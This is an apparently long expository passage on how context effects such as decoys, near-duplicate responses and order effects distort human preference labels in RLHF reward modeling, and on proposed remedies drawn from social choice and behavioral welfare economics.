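These simulated people violate IIA without being irrational, and a single person can do the same. Someone who wants a short answer on 40% of occasions will choose the short one 40% of the time, whether she sees one detailed alternative or three equally good ones. The odds of her choosing the short answer over any particular detailed one rise from 0.67 to 2, although her tastes have not changed. The mistake is in the formula, which predicts that adding versions of the detailed answer will make her choose the short one less often.

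### What pairs remove and what they keep

Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is not pronounced when a team fits a reward model to ordinary pairwise data. A mixed set of two always contains one message of each kind, so *F* in their condition is exactly one half, and the majority's preference cannot lose.

How a team obtains its pairs matters, however. Xu and colleagues suggest converting a choice from a larger set into several pairwise choices, but warn that this may have its own flaws. In their three-message case, the obvious conversion, which counts each chosen message as beating each rejected one, doesn't change the result. Per 100 annotators, the majority's messages beat the minority's 60 times, while the minority's message wins 80 times because each of the 40 people who choose it adds two wins. Its fitted lead is again ln(4/3).

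Full rankings would restore the right order, because the 60 people in the majority would each rank both of their messages above the minority's, giving 120 wins against 80. But splitting a ranking into pairs can't remove a decoy's influence, because any judgment that D changed carries over into the pairs.

Comparisons contain fewer context effects when annotators saw only the two responses being compared. *DeepHalo* (2026) presents a neural model of choice that corrects an option's base value for each other option present, as Pfannschmidt and colleagues do, and also corrects it for combinations of the others. With two responses on the screen, only the correction for a single opponent can arise. No third response can act as a decoy, make another look like a compromise, or split another's supporters.

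Annotators' judgment of a response can still depend on which response it is paired with, so cycles remain possible. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. If the team collects equal numbers of each comparison, all three responses get the same score. If it collects eight times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the best fit puts A first, C second and B last. The model then predicts that B beats C 46% of the time, although 60% of annotators prefer B. Responses on earlier screens and the order of the two responses on the current screen can also affect judgments. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) note in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that people may tend to select the first option, and recommend randomizing the order to average this out.

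A decoy D can affect scores even when it never appears on the same screen as both A and B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when pairs are drawn uniformly at random, the fitted scores rank responses by their average chance of beating the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Suppose annotators split evenly between A and B, A beats D 95% of the time because D is plainly a worse version of A, and B beats D 80% of the time because some annotators prefer D's strengths. With equal numbers of each pair, the best fit scores A about 0.25 higher than B because A beats D more often, even though annotators still split evenly between A and B.

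This can reverse a majority too. Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated five voters choosing a favorite color. Three ranked blue first, then red, then green, and two ranked red first, then green, then blue. Blue beats red by three votes to two when they are the only options. When green is added, red wins 7 votes across its head-to-head comparisons and blue wins 6. The team trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 pairwise labels from these voters. With the standard method, the trained model almost always answered blue when the data covered two colors and red when they covered three.

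Maura-Rivero and colleagues call this a violation of IIA, which in voting theory means that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two. When Xu and colleagues say that the standard method assumes IIA, they mean the condition on odds introduced earlier. The fitted formula satisfies the odds condition, but the ranking it produces from a group's votes violates the voting condition.

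Pairwise comparisons also leave out information that a better model would need. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) replaces the standard formula with one in which people who like one response may also tend to like another, as with "cat" and "feline". It proves that these correlations cannot be learned from pairwise choices, and argues for asking annotators to pick the best of three. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues, that pairs can be insufficient when annotators differ in ways the data do not record. A team that collects only pairs avoids Xu and colleagues' reversal but lacks the data that would show which responses people see as near-duplicates.

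According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pairwise comparisons remain common in 2026, though datasets may also contain longer rankings. This doesn't show how any particular developer chooses which responses appear together, or whether its pairs began as longer lists. Data from products can also take a different form. Xu and colleagues point to tools that suggest several replies to a customer service worker and record which one the worker picks. Single choices from larger sets like these are the format most exposed to the reversal.

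### Duplicate responses and two remedies

Near-copies distort pairwise data by adding opponents. In a variant of the earlier example, 60% of annotators prefer B to A, while A still beats D 95% of the time and B beats D 80% of the time. B has the higher average win rate, at 70% against 67.5%. Adding a copy of D raises A's average to 76.7% and B's to 73.3%, so A moves ahead even though the copy gives the team no new information.

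Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit is vulnerable to such near-copies, which they call approximate clones. Their remedy gives each response a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison is then weighted by the product of its two responses' weights. In a two-dimensional example, a response at one corner of a square has a weight of 0.375. With a near-copy beside it, the two have a combined weight of only 0.42, because they mostly split the original weight. They also prove that adding a close enough copy barely changes the weighted fit, provided that annotators value similar responses similarly.

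Procaccia and colleagues also had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art overtook it once they added near-copies. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards both times. They say that the example does not show how common near-copies are in practice. Their proofs also assume many comparisons between every two responses, whereas a newly generated response may appear in only one, so they suggest grouping similar responses.

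The similarity measure is another weak point. Adding "not" can make a correct answer wrong while barely changing the text, and a method that treats the two answers as copies would weight their comparisons wrongly. Even a perfect measure would correct only the weight of each comparison. If a decoy has already changed the label on A against B, the weighted fit still learns from the changed label.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose dropping the single score and training the policy towards a maximal lottery, a voting rule that assigns each possible response a probability. It chooses the probabilities so that no other mixture of responses would beat this one in an expected majority vote. If one response beats every other head to head, it gets a probability of 1. If three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next by the same margin, each gets a third. In the color experiment, a policy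 trained this way kept answering blue when green was added to the data, and it spread its answers about evenly when the voters' preferences formed a cycle.

Maximal lotteries are also robust to exact clones, according to the voting literature that Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite, but they did not test this. They used three color words in their experiments and looked up the head-to-head shares in the simulated data, so the policy did not depend on a learned model of preferences between long texts. Like the weighted fit, the method takes the labels as given. In the mixture of pairs and triples that opened this section, the pooled labels favor A over B by 110 to 88. A maximal lottery would therefore always choose A, as would a policy that maximized the single score without a penalty, even though annotators who saw only the two answers had no preference between them.

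## Why treat context effects as errors and remove them?

A designer who thinks a decoy has distorted the labels will want to correct them. The argument is that a decoy almost nobody wants, such as C in the bread example, gives no evidence about whether A or B is better. A preference that flips when C appears doesn't show which answer the policy should write for a user who never sees C, so the flip must come from how the team measured the preference.

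The first step is disputable because a set of options can carry information about its members. The conclusion is also incomplete, because it implies that one of the annotator's two judgments is a poor guide without identifying which. Seeing C may have distorted her preference for A, or it may have made her notice how much she values brevity. A designer who wants to remove the effect needs a reason to trust one judgment over the other.

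### Choosing which judgments count

Economists face the same problem when someone's choices conflict and a policymaker wants to know what would make that person better off. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe each choice by a menu of options and an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that the policymaker considers irrelevant to the person's welfare. Examples include the default option, the way someone presents the information, and a number that the person happened to hear beforehand. The policymaker first decides which situations to take guidance from. Within those, *x* ranks above *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available:

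$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d) \ \text{ for every } (X,d) \in G \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

Here *X* is the menu, *d* the ancillary condition, *G* the set of situations that count, and *C*(*X*, *d*) what the person chooses.

The annotator in the bread example chose A when shown only A and B, but chose B when C was also present. If both situations count, neither A nor B ranks above the other. B still ranks above C, provided she never picks C when B is available.

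This ranking can't run in a circle. If A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, a person offered all three could choose none of them, because each would have another on the menu that rules it out. But she does choose something. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other ranking draws more distinctions without overruling some choice the person made in a situation that counts.

So far, the method has not removed the context effect and has only left A and B unranked. It can be even less decisive when the size of the menu affects the choice. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor but takes nothing when there are thirty. They accept that either the jam or nothing could be the best choice from the thirty.

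Removing context effects requires excluding some situations, which Bernheim and Rangel allow when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. They define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation that conflicts with choices made in ones that are not suspect. If a designer could show that annotators misread A or B when C was on the screen, the judgment made with C would not count, and A would rank above B.

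Bernheim and Rangel also discuss two shortcuts, and reward modeling already uses something like both. The first is to trust only choices between two options, as a team does when it collects only pairwise comparisons. This loses the guarantee that preferences won't run in a circle, because the proof depends on a choice from all three options. The second is to follow whichever choice is more common, as a team roughly does when it pools labels. Bernheim and Rangel object that the count depends on how one divides up situations, and that a rare situation may be the best one for judging.

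Their method was designed for one person whose choices are known, while preference data pool many people's choices and contain mistakes. A single mistaken choice of B over A would stop A from ranking above B. A designer would need a looser rule, such as ranking A above B if most annotators prefer A in every comparison set. Even this rule can't rank A and B in the bread example, because the majority's preference reverses when C is added.

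Scoring each response can't represent the result either. If A and B had equal scores, a slightly improved A, with one typo corrected, would beat B. But annotators might still prefer B to the improved A whenever C appears, and then those two would be unranked as well.

### How a decoy could cause a mistake

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, offer a reason to distrust the judgment made with C present. In their model each option has a fixed value, but people find it hard to weigh one attribute against another and so have only a noisy impression of which option is better. The chance of choosing the better of two options is Φ(√τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ measures how easy the comparison is. The chance is 50% when τ is zero and rises as τ grows. For options with several attributes, τ increases with the ratio

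$$\frac{|U(x)-U(y)|}{\sum_k |\beta_k (x_k - y_k)|}$$

where *U* is the option's total value and β the weight of each attribute. The ratio is 1 if one option is at least as good on every attribute, and close to 0 if large advantages and disadvantages almost cancel out.

If the annotator counts a point of accuracy twice as much as a point of brevity, answer A is worth 22, B 20 and C 17. The ratio is 0.2 for A against B, 0.45 for A against C, and 1 for B against C. She can see at once that B beats C, but the other two comparisons are hard.

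In the extreme case, she learns that B beats C and learns nothing about A. If she had no prior reason to favor any of the three, three rankings remain equally likely: A, B, C; B, A, C; and B, C, A. B is ahead of A in two of them, so from what she knows, B is more likely to be the better option, although A is worth more. Shubatt and Yang prove more generally that if a poor option is easier to compare with B than with A, and A and B are hard enough to compare with each other, someone who sees the poor option will choose B over A more than half the time.

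When people see only two options, the model predicts noise without bias, so they choose the better option more often than not. This supplies the reason the argument lacked for trusting comparisons made without a third option. The model also changes the argument's first step, because the annotator does learn something true about B from seeing C, which is that B isn't the worst of the three. Seeing C misleads her because she can't see as easily that A beats C too.

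Shubatt and Yang tested the first half of this account on large sets of choices between two options. When people faced the same problem twice, they were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on the hardest tradeoffs than on the easiest. The model explained 70% of the predictable variation in choices between options with several attributes, and over 90% for lotteries and for payments at different dates. For decoys, though, Shubatt and Yang rely on earlier studies. The account doesn't obviously explain why Liu and Trueblood found that decoys reduced the share of choices going to the option they were meant to help. It also assumes that each option has a fixed value, which proponents of the preference view dispute.

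Even if Shubatt and Yang's model is right, collecting only pairs doesn't fully solve the problem. A response can still get a higher score because it beats an inferior version of itself more often than its rival beats that version, as A did with D in the earlier example. Their model predicts this kind of gap in win rates because D is easier to compare with A than with B. The Bradley–Terry model has no term for ease of comparison, so the gap counts as evidence that A is better than B.

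### Reducing the weight of suspect labels

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to remove bias after the labels have come in. They start from a version of the Bradley–Terry model with an extra factor β, which expresses how reliably a label follows the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))\big)$$

Most teams use the same β for every label. Horter and colleagues give each label its own:

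$$\beta_i = \sigma\big(k\,(\theta - D_i)\big)$$

An AI judge estimates *D*, the probability that bias influenced the label. A label loses half its weight when *D* equals the threshold θ, and *k* sets how sharply the weight falls around that point. On the larger of their two datasets, they used *k* = 30 and θ = 0.40. A label with an estimated 30% chance of bias then gets a weight β of 0.95, one with 50% gets 0.05, and one with 60% gets 0.002, which leaves it almost no influence on training.

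The first dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions about eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The second, CogBias, has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each item to two answers, one correct and one that the bias would lead people to choose. They simulated biased annotators instead of using human ones, normally with three labels favoring the biased answer for every one favoring the correct answer. They then trained a reward model and a policy, both based on Mistral-7B, a small open model.

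The table shows how often the policy gave the correct answer on new CogBias questions. Before any of this training, the model was right 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels per correct label | Same β for every label | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for each correct one, ordinary training taught the policy to give the biased answer almost every time. The judge prevented this by reducing the influence of most of the biased labels. On BRU, the policy was right about 49% of the time with the judge and about 10% without it. But the BRU test had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, the policy trained on CogBias with the judge did about as well as the untrained model.

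How well the method works depends on how well the judge recognizes a bias. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases in CogBias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where the judge was right less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also used known answers to tune the system. They chose *k* and θ on a validation set, and for CogBias they used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the biases that the judge consistently got wrong, so that they could reverse its verdicts on them.

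All of this is possible because their questions have correct answers. In the Linda problem, for example, people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That can't be right, whatever anyone prefers, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Most questions of preference have no such answer. For example, no comparable fact settles how much accuracy a reader should give up for a shorter explanation of bread.

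A decoy's effect would also be harder for the judge to detect. In these experiments, the judge decides which of two answers is more biased, so the error is visible in the answer itself. But B is a reasonable answer about bread, and only the reason for choosing it may be suspect. With C present, 55 of 100 annotators chose B. If the 40 who would have chosen B without C still did so, the decoy caused 15 of the 55 choices, or 27%. A judge who knew this and gave every B label a 27% chance of bias would leave each with a β of about 0.98, so almost all of the context effect would remain. A judge who flagged all 55 would discard 40 sincere judgments.

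Reducing the weight of every label from a suspect comparison set equally doesn't help either. Horter and colleagues tried something similar on BRU, with weights that depended on the question but not on which answer the annotator chose. Accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with ordinary training, because the biased labels still outnumbered the correct ones three to one. For decoys, a team that also has judgments of the bare pair could drop the three-way judgments entirely, but it would then be relying on the bare pair and would no longer need a judge.

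Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences which a bias can hide. They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what someone said risks being paternalistic, but say they do this only where psychologists have long established that people choose less rationally. This defense is weaker for decoys, because researchers dispute whether the attraction effect replicates.

### Changing how annotators judge

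A team can also try to prevent the error. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn to give judgments that fit a chosen formula. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses one point for each move, and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short paths.

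People can judge a path by the points it earns or by how close its decisions come to the best possible play. These standards differ, for instance, when a vehicle collects a coin while heading away from the goal. The team tried several ways of steering people towards each standard and compared those people with control groups.

| What the team changed | People per group | Shift towards points earned | Shift towards quality of decisions |
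|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number beside each path | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Trained people to use the standard | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Trained people in one game, tested them in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changed the wording of the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

In the last row, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups said which path had better immediate outcomes, or which reflected better decision-making. The wording had small and sometimes unexpected effects. In a version of the game with random teleports, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping to steer them towards judging by expected results, but the only significant shift was towards judging by the quality of decisions.

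A team worried about decoys could use the same tools, for example by training annotators to compare A with B before looking at C. It is unknown whether this would work, because the experiments had no decoys and the groups were small except in the first row. The tool in that row also required the true reward, which a team collecting preferences to learn the reward doesn't have.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express a preference without changing the underlying reward. This is a reasonable description of their game, because the researchers had set the points and taught them to everyone. For the same reason, the experiments can't show whether training would leave people's own values unchanged when nobody has given them a score to use. The team moved people towards either of two conflicting standards, so a change in people's judgments isn't evidence that the new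 judgments are truer.

Such training can reveal a preference or instill one, depending on what it teaches. An annotator who learns to hide C and reread A and B still decides for herself how much brevity matters. If she is instead taught to count accuracy double, she will also ignore the decoy, but the designer will have chosen that weight. A reward model would then fit her labels very well, but this would show only that she had followed instructions. A better fit may not produce a better reward either. Training people to judge by points earned made their choices fit the formula more closely, yet the reward functions learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly.

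### Balancing what annotators see

The least intrusive method is to arrange the comparisons so that biases cancel out, without changing how annotators work. For order effects, the team can simply randomize which response comes first. Suppose that 60% of annotators would choose A if order had no effect, and that being first adds 0.5 to a response's score. A then wins 71% of the time when it comes first and 48% when it comes second, or about 59% overall in random order. The lead shrinks slightly, but under these assumptions the better response always stays ahead. Horter and colleagues also guard against order effects by showing the CogBias judge each pair in both orders.

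Balancing the comparison sets is harder. For each set with C, a worse version of B, the team would need a matching set with a worse version of A, such as an answer with 8 for accuracy and 3 for brevity. In the bread example, C roughly halves the odds of A against B. If the matching decoy raises them by the same factor, A's share of the choices between A and B is 42% in one set and 76% in the other. The average is 59%, close to the 60% from the bare pair. This works whether decoys attract or repel, as long as the two effects are equal and opposite. If the second decoy is only half as strong as the first on the scale of scores, the average falls to 55%.

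A team completely controls the order of responses, but a model generates the responses themselves, and someone has to identify which ones are worse versions of others. Balancing also doesn't correct individual judgments. If C changed a judgment, the changed label is still in the data, along with another that errs in the opposite direction.

### Is there an undistorted preference to recover?

Correcting a judgment seems to require an underlying correct one. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that economists who correct people's choices in this way imagine an "inner rational agent" inside each person, with consistent preferences that the person's psychology prevents it from acting on. The economists describe the psychology that causes the supposed mistakes, but they take the agent's rationality for granted without describing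 its psychology.

In one of their examples, students put a price on a coffee mug. Students who chose between a mug and money valued it at a median of \$3.12. Others received the mug first and then said what they would sell it for, and their median was \$7.12. A standard explanation is that people feel losses more strongly than gains. It is hard to see why owning a mug for a few minutes should double its value, but the explanation doesn't show that either price is right.

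Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product under confusing tariffs, many customers fail to choose the cheapest, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less. Horter and colleagues' test questions are like the tariff example, because an answer can be wrong whatever the annotator thinks of it. The choice between A and B is more like the mug example. If C makes the annotator give more attention to brevity, that explains why her judgment changed, but it doesn't establish how much attention brevity deserved.

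According to *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defenders of purified preferences, including the philosopher Daniel Hausman, have usually replied that they don't need an inner agent. The paper proposes to base purification on structural rationality, meaning whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of on the reasoning that produced them. This avoids assuming an inner agent, but it doesn't tell a designer how to correct the annotator, because she would be consistent whether she always preferred A to B or always preferred B to A.

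Bernheim answers with a framework that he and Rangel developed before the objection was made. It defines welfare by what people choose, so it needs no preference behind the choices. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents this as an advantage over approaches that depend on assumptions about underlying objectives which may be impossible to verify. The framework defines a mistake as a misunderstanding of the options, which a designer can look for directly, for instance by asking annotators whether they noticed the missing step in B. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that the framework withstands Sugden's criticism. Sugden (2021), responding to six commentaries on a later book, maintained that most normative behavioral economics still relies on an inner rational agent.

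Bernheim and Rangel's reply seems to justify removing some context effects, but fewer than the error view needs. It supports discarding a judgment when evidence shows that the annotator misread the answers, and Shubatt and Yang's work suggests looking for such evidence where tradeoffs are hard. If she understood both answers and her judgment still flips with the context, the framework doesn't rank either answer above the other. A designer could still train on judgments of the pair alone, on the grounds that users will see one answer without C beside it. That reason doesn't require a hidden chooser, but it depends on what users actually see and compare.

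## Why treat context effects as part of what people want?

Removing context effects improves a reward only if judgments made without them are a better guide to what people want. There are three reasons to doubt that they always are. An annotator may learn something about a response from the others shown with it. The other responses may change what she is doing when she picks it. Or she may have no settled opinion of it until she can compare it with something. These reasons are easy to confuse, but each calls for a different kind of reward.

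### The comparison set carries information

Suppose an annotator reads an answer about a medicine that lists three other drugs it interacts with. Unless she is a pharmacist, she can't tell whether three is thorough or careless. Then she sees a second answer that lists nine, and she marks the first one down. Her standards haven't changed, but she now has some idea of how much there was to list.

*Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that Sher and McKenzie published in 2014. Students set salaries for applicants to a programming job. Applicant A had a grade average of 3.8 and had written 10 programs in a language called YT. Applicant B had an average of 3.1 and had written 70. The researchers had invented YT, so the students couldn't know whether 10 programs was a lot. Students who saw only A offered a higher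 salary than students who saw only B, but students who saw both applicants offered B more. The psychologist Christopher Hsee had reported the same pattern in 1996, and he and his colleagues argued that people give an unfamiliar attribute more weight when they can compare options.

Sher and McKenzie also asked the students what low, average and high YT experience would look like among the applicants. The estimates leaned towards the values each student had seen. A student who had seen only B therefore had some reason to think that 70 programs was ordinary, so B seemed to have no strength to offset its weak grades. A student who had seen both could tell that 70 was high.

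The researchers then gave each student's estimates to a new participant, as background facts about the applicants. Each new participant judged only one applicant, so a side-by-side comparison can't have changed how much weight they gave to grades and experience. A again got the higher salary when the estimates came from students who had seen one applicant, and B did when they came from students who had seen both. Different beliefs about the normal range were therefore enough to produce the reversal.

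This doesn't prove that beliefs caused the whole reversal in the first group. McKenzie and colleagues cite stronger evidence of causation for a related effect, in which people think more highly of a basketball player when they read the percentage of shots he made rather than the percentage he missed. Leong and colleagues (2017) found that this effect weakened when they blocked the inference that the player was above average. The reversal itself is also less certain than the difference between separate and joint judgments. When *Choice Bracketing revisited* repeated Hsee's study, people who judged the candidates separately gave valuations that differed by 0.47 standard deviations, but people who judged them together valued them about equally, so the preference did not reverse.

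Inference can also produce attraction and compromise effects. A shopper may know that she cares about quality more than most people do but not know how good the products in a category get, so the products on the shelf help her work out which one suits her. Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, measured how much of these effects such inference explains. According to McKenzie and colleagues, participants first compared their own tastes with other consumers'. They then saw two or three products from each category and estimated how good each was relative to everything on the market. The researchers used these answers to calculate how far a third product should shift each person's choice, and observed the actual choices a week later. Inference accounted for two-thirds of the average context effect and about half of the variation between product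 categories.

In AI feedback, a response can also be evidence about the model that wrote it. Amartya Sen, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), imagined someone who accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance but would leave if the acquaintance also offered cocaine, because the guest learns something about the host from the second offer. Similarly, if a third response about bread contains an invented citation, an annotator has reason to doubt the citations in answer A, which came from the same model, and to prefer answer B, which cites nothing. Her judgment violates IIA, but she is right to use what she has learned about the model.

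### Why a useful hint can still spoil the data

A decoy can help even someone who already knows the normal range. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes et al., 2016) models a person choosing between gambles, each with a chance of winning and a prize. She roughly estimates what each gamble is worth, which is hard because it means combining the chance with the prize. She also notices which gamble has the better chance and which has the bigger prize, which is easier. She then picks the gamble with the highest expected value given both kinds of observation.

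In simulations, as the estimates became noisier, this person lost less than someone who relied on them alone. Her choices showed attraction and compromise effects, and the attraction effect vanished when the estimates contained no noise. With three settings adjusted to fit earlier experiments by Wedell, the model came within about 1.2 percentage points of the observed rates on average. It also reproduced the lack of an effect when the decoy was no closer to one option than to the other. Howes and colleagues conclude that the person's preferences stay the same when her choice reverses.

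In an experiment by Pettibone, people had between two and eight seconds to look at the options. Attraction and compromise effects were weaker when people had less time. Annotators who work more slowly may therefore show larger effects, so designers should be cautious about blaming these effects on carelessness.

This is compatible with Shubatt and Yang's account of how a decoy leads someone to the worse option. When an annotator knows only that B beats C, and the three responses are independent, B is better than A two times in three, so choosing B is the best she can do even though it is wrong one time in three.

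This defense of the annotator does not apply well to the team that collects her labels. She makes one choice from a rough impression, so any hint is useful to her. The team can average out independent errors by asking a thousand annotators to compare A with B directly. If those annotators also see C, they all use the same hint, and pooling their labels counts it a thousand times. Each annotator can therefore make the best possible choice while the pooled labels are less accurate than if everyone had seen only A and B.

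The hint is also weaker if C isn't an independent response. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* states the assumption that a decoy is informative when people can regard all the options as samples from a common environment. If C is a copy of B with one sentence spoiled, B beats C however good or bad B is, so learning that B beats C leaves the chance that B beats A at one half. If C is equally likely to be a spoiled copy or an independent response, the chance is 5/9, or about 56%, compared with two-thirds when C is known to be independent. A policy that writes several responses to the same prompt may well produce such near-copies, and an annotator who doesn't know this will give the comparison too much weight.

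The policy also determines what looks normal. If every response lists two or three of a medicine's nine known interactions, a response with three seems thorough. McKenzie and colleagues point out that even the best possible inference will mislead when the options are unrepresentative and the person doesn't know it. They suggest giving people the missing facts, such as the average score on an unfamiliar test. Similarly, a team could tell annotators that the medicine has nine known interactions, or show them a reference answer before they judge.

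This remedy also shows what kind of reward the argument from information supports. Write an annotator's judgment of response *y* in comparison set *S* as

$$J(y,S) = E\big[\,V(y,\theta)\mid S\,\big]$$

where θ stands for facts she is unsure of, such as how many interactions exist, *V* is how much she would value the response if she knew them, and *E* is her average over what θ might be, given what she has seen. Her judgment depends on *S*, but *V* does not. Once she knows θ, the comparison set no longer matters. A designer who accepts this argument should still want a context-free score, because the underlying preference is stable. The argument is against assuming that the judgment made with less information is the purer one.

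Context can affect choices even when people see only two options at a time. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment by Müller-Trede and colleagues (2015), in which people chose between sound systems with three invented attributes. System A beat B on two attributes, B beat C on two, and C beat A on two. Someone who sees one pair at a time, gives the attributes about equal weight and forgets earlier pairs has good reason to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. A third of the participants showed statistically significant violations of a standard test of consistent preferences, as did more than half in a second task. On this account, they had consistent preferences at each moment but kept learning different things about what counted as a good value for each attribute. If a reward model were trained on their choices, its data would contain any cycles but not the learning that produced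 them.

### The set can change what someone is choosing

In Sen's best-known example, a polite guest at dinner would like the last apple in the fruit basket but doesn't take it. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Adding an apple makes her choose something she had turned down, which violates IIA and even the weaker rule of regularity. She turns down the last apple because taking it would leave none for anyone else. She hasn't made a mistake, and she learns nothing about the first apple from the presence of the second.

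Something similar can happen with AI responses. Suppose a user asks for a one-line biography of herself for a conference program. The assistant offers a modest version and a warm one, and she takes the modest one because she would be embarrassed to pick the most flattering. If the assistant adds a gushing version and leaves the other two unchanged, she takes the warm one, because it is no longer the most flattering.

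An invented example shows what a reward model would need in order to represent this. She values the modest version at 5, the warm one at 7 and the gushing one at 6, but picking the most flattering version on offer reduces its value to her by 4.

| What she sees | Modest | Warm | Gushing | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions | 5 | 7 − 4 = 3 | absent | Modest |
| Three versions | 5 | 7 | 6 − 4 = 2 | Warm |
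| One version, which the assistant chose | 5 | 7 | 6 | None to make; she would like the warm one best |

A reward that takes only the prompt and the response can't fit the first two rows, but it can fit both if it also takes as input whether the response is the most flattering on offer. So this argument supports a context-conditioned reward, though a much simpler one than a model that adjusts for every response on the screen.

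The last row limits the argument. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen describes a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair but won't rush to take it himself. Similarly, the user may be happy to receive the warm biography as long as she didn't have to pick it. If the assistant will return a single response, the set of three gives the right answer and the bare pair gives the wrong one, because her choice from the pair reflects the embarrassment of choosing. A designer therefore can't assume that pairs come closest to what users want, and needs to know whether users will choose for themselves.

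This kind of redescription can also go too far. If "B, with C on the screen" always counted as a different option from "B, with C absent", no judgment could violate IIA, and every context effect would become a preference. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Leaving none for others is such a difference, and for many people avoiding self-praise is too. Appearing on the screen with a slightly worse answer about bread is not, at least if the annotator has learned nothing from that answer.

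In many of the cases that do pass, the reward model doesn't need the comparison set as an input. If a user asks for another poem, a good one shouldn't repeat the first, so its value depends on an earlier response. A reward model that reads the whole conversation as the prompt can take that earlier poem into account. It needs a new input only for what the annotator saw that isn't in the prompt, such as the rejected biographies.

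### There may be no context-free value

Both arguments so far allow that a person places a definite value on a fully described option. Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006) questioned this in *Decision by Sampling*. In their theory, an option's value is its rank among whatever comes to mind, because people have no internal scale for an amount of money or the length of an answer. They compare it with other amounts or lengths, some on the screen and some from memory, and count how often it comes out ahead. *Local Choices*, a review of such theories, describes how a person takes an attribute, compares the options on it with a sampled value, and eventually chooses the option that has won most often.

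Suppose answer A about bread has 150 words and answer B has 100. The annotator remembers five earlier answers. A is more accurate than four of them and B is more accurate than two. She gives accuracy and brevity equal attention, so an answer's value is the average of the share of comparisons it wins on accuracy and the share it wins on brevity.

| Lengths she remembers | A is shorter than | B is shorter than | Value of A | Value of B |
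|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 80, 90, 200, 400 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6 | (0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4 |
| 60, 110, 120, 130, 140 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4 | (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6 |

In the first row, no remembered answer falls between 100 and 150 words, so she doesn't penalize A for its 50 extra words. In the second, four do, and she prefers B. A, B and the way she judges them are the same in both rows. The remembered answers widen or narrow the gap between the two options, which can reverse a direct choice between them, unlike a contrast effect that lowers both ratings equally.

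If the theory is right, people who judge a response alone still compare it with things they remember. In *Gamble Evaluation and Evoked Reference Sets*, McKenzie and Sher (2016) discuss a case in which people found a gamble with a chance of winning \$9 only moderately attractive. Others rated the same gamble much more highly when it also included a chance of losing 5 cents, even though this made it strictly worse. As the paper's title suggests, the two descriptions may bring different reference sets to mind, with \$9 looking large when compared with a loss of 5 cents.

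The theory also predicts that values in someone's surroundings will affect unrelated choices. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, which extends the theory to choices among several options, describes a test of this by Ungemach, Stewart and Reimers (2011). They offered shoppers leaving a supermarket a choice between two gambles and reported that the prices the shoppers had just seen influenced which one they took.

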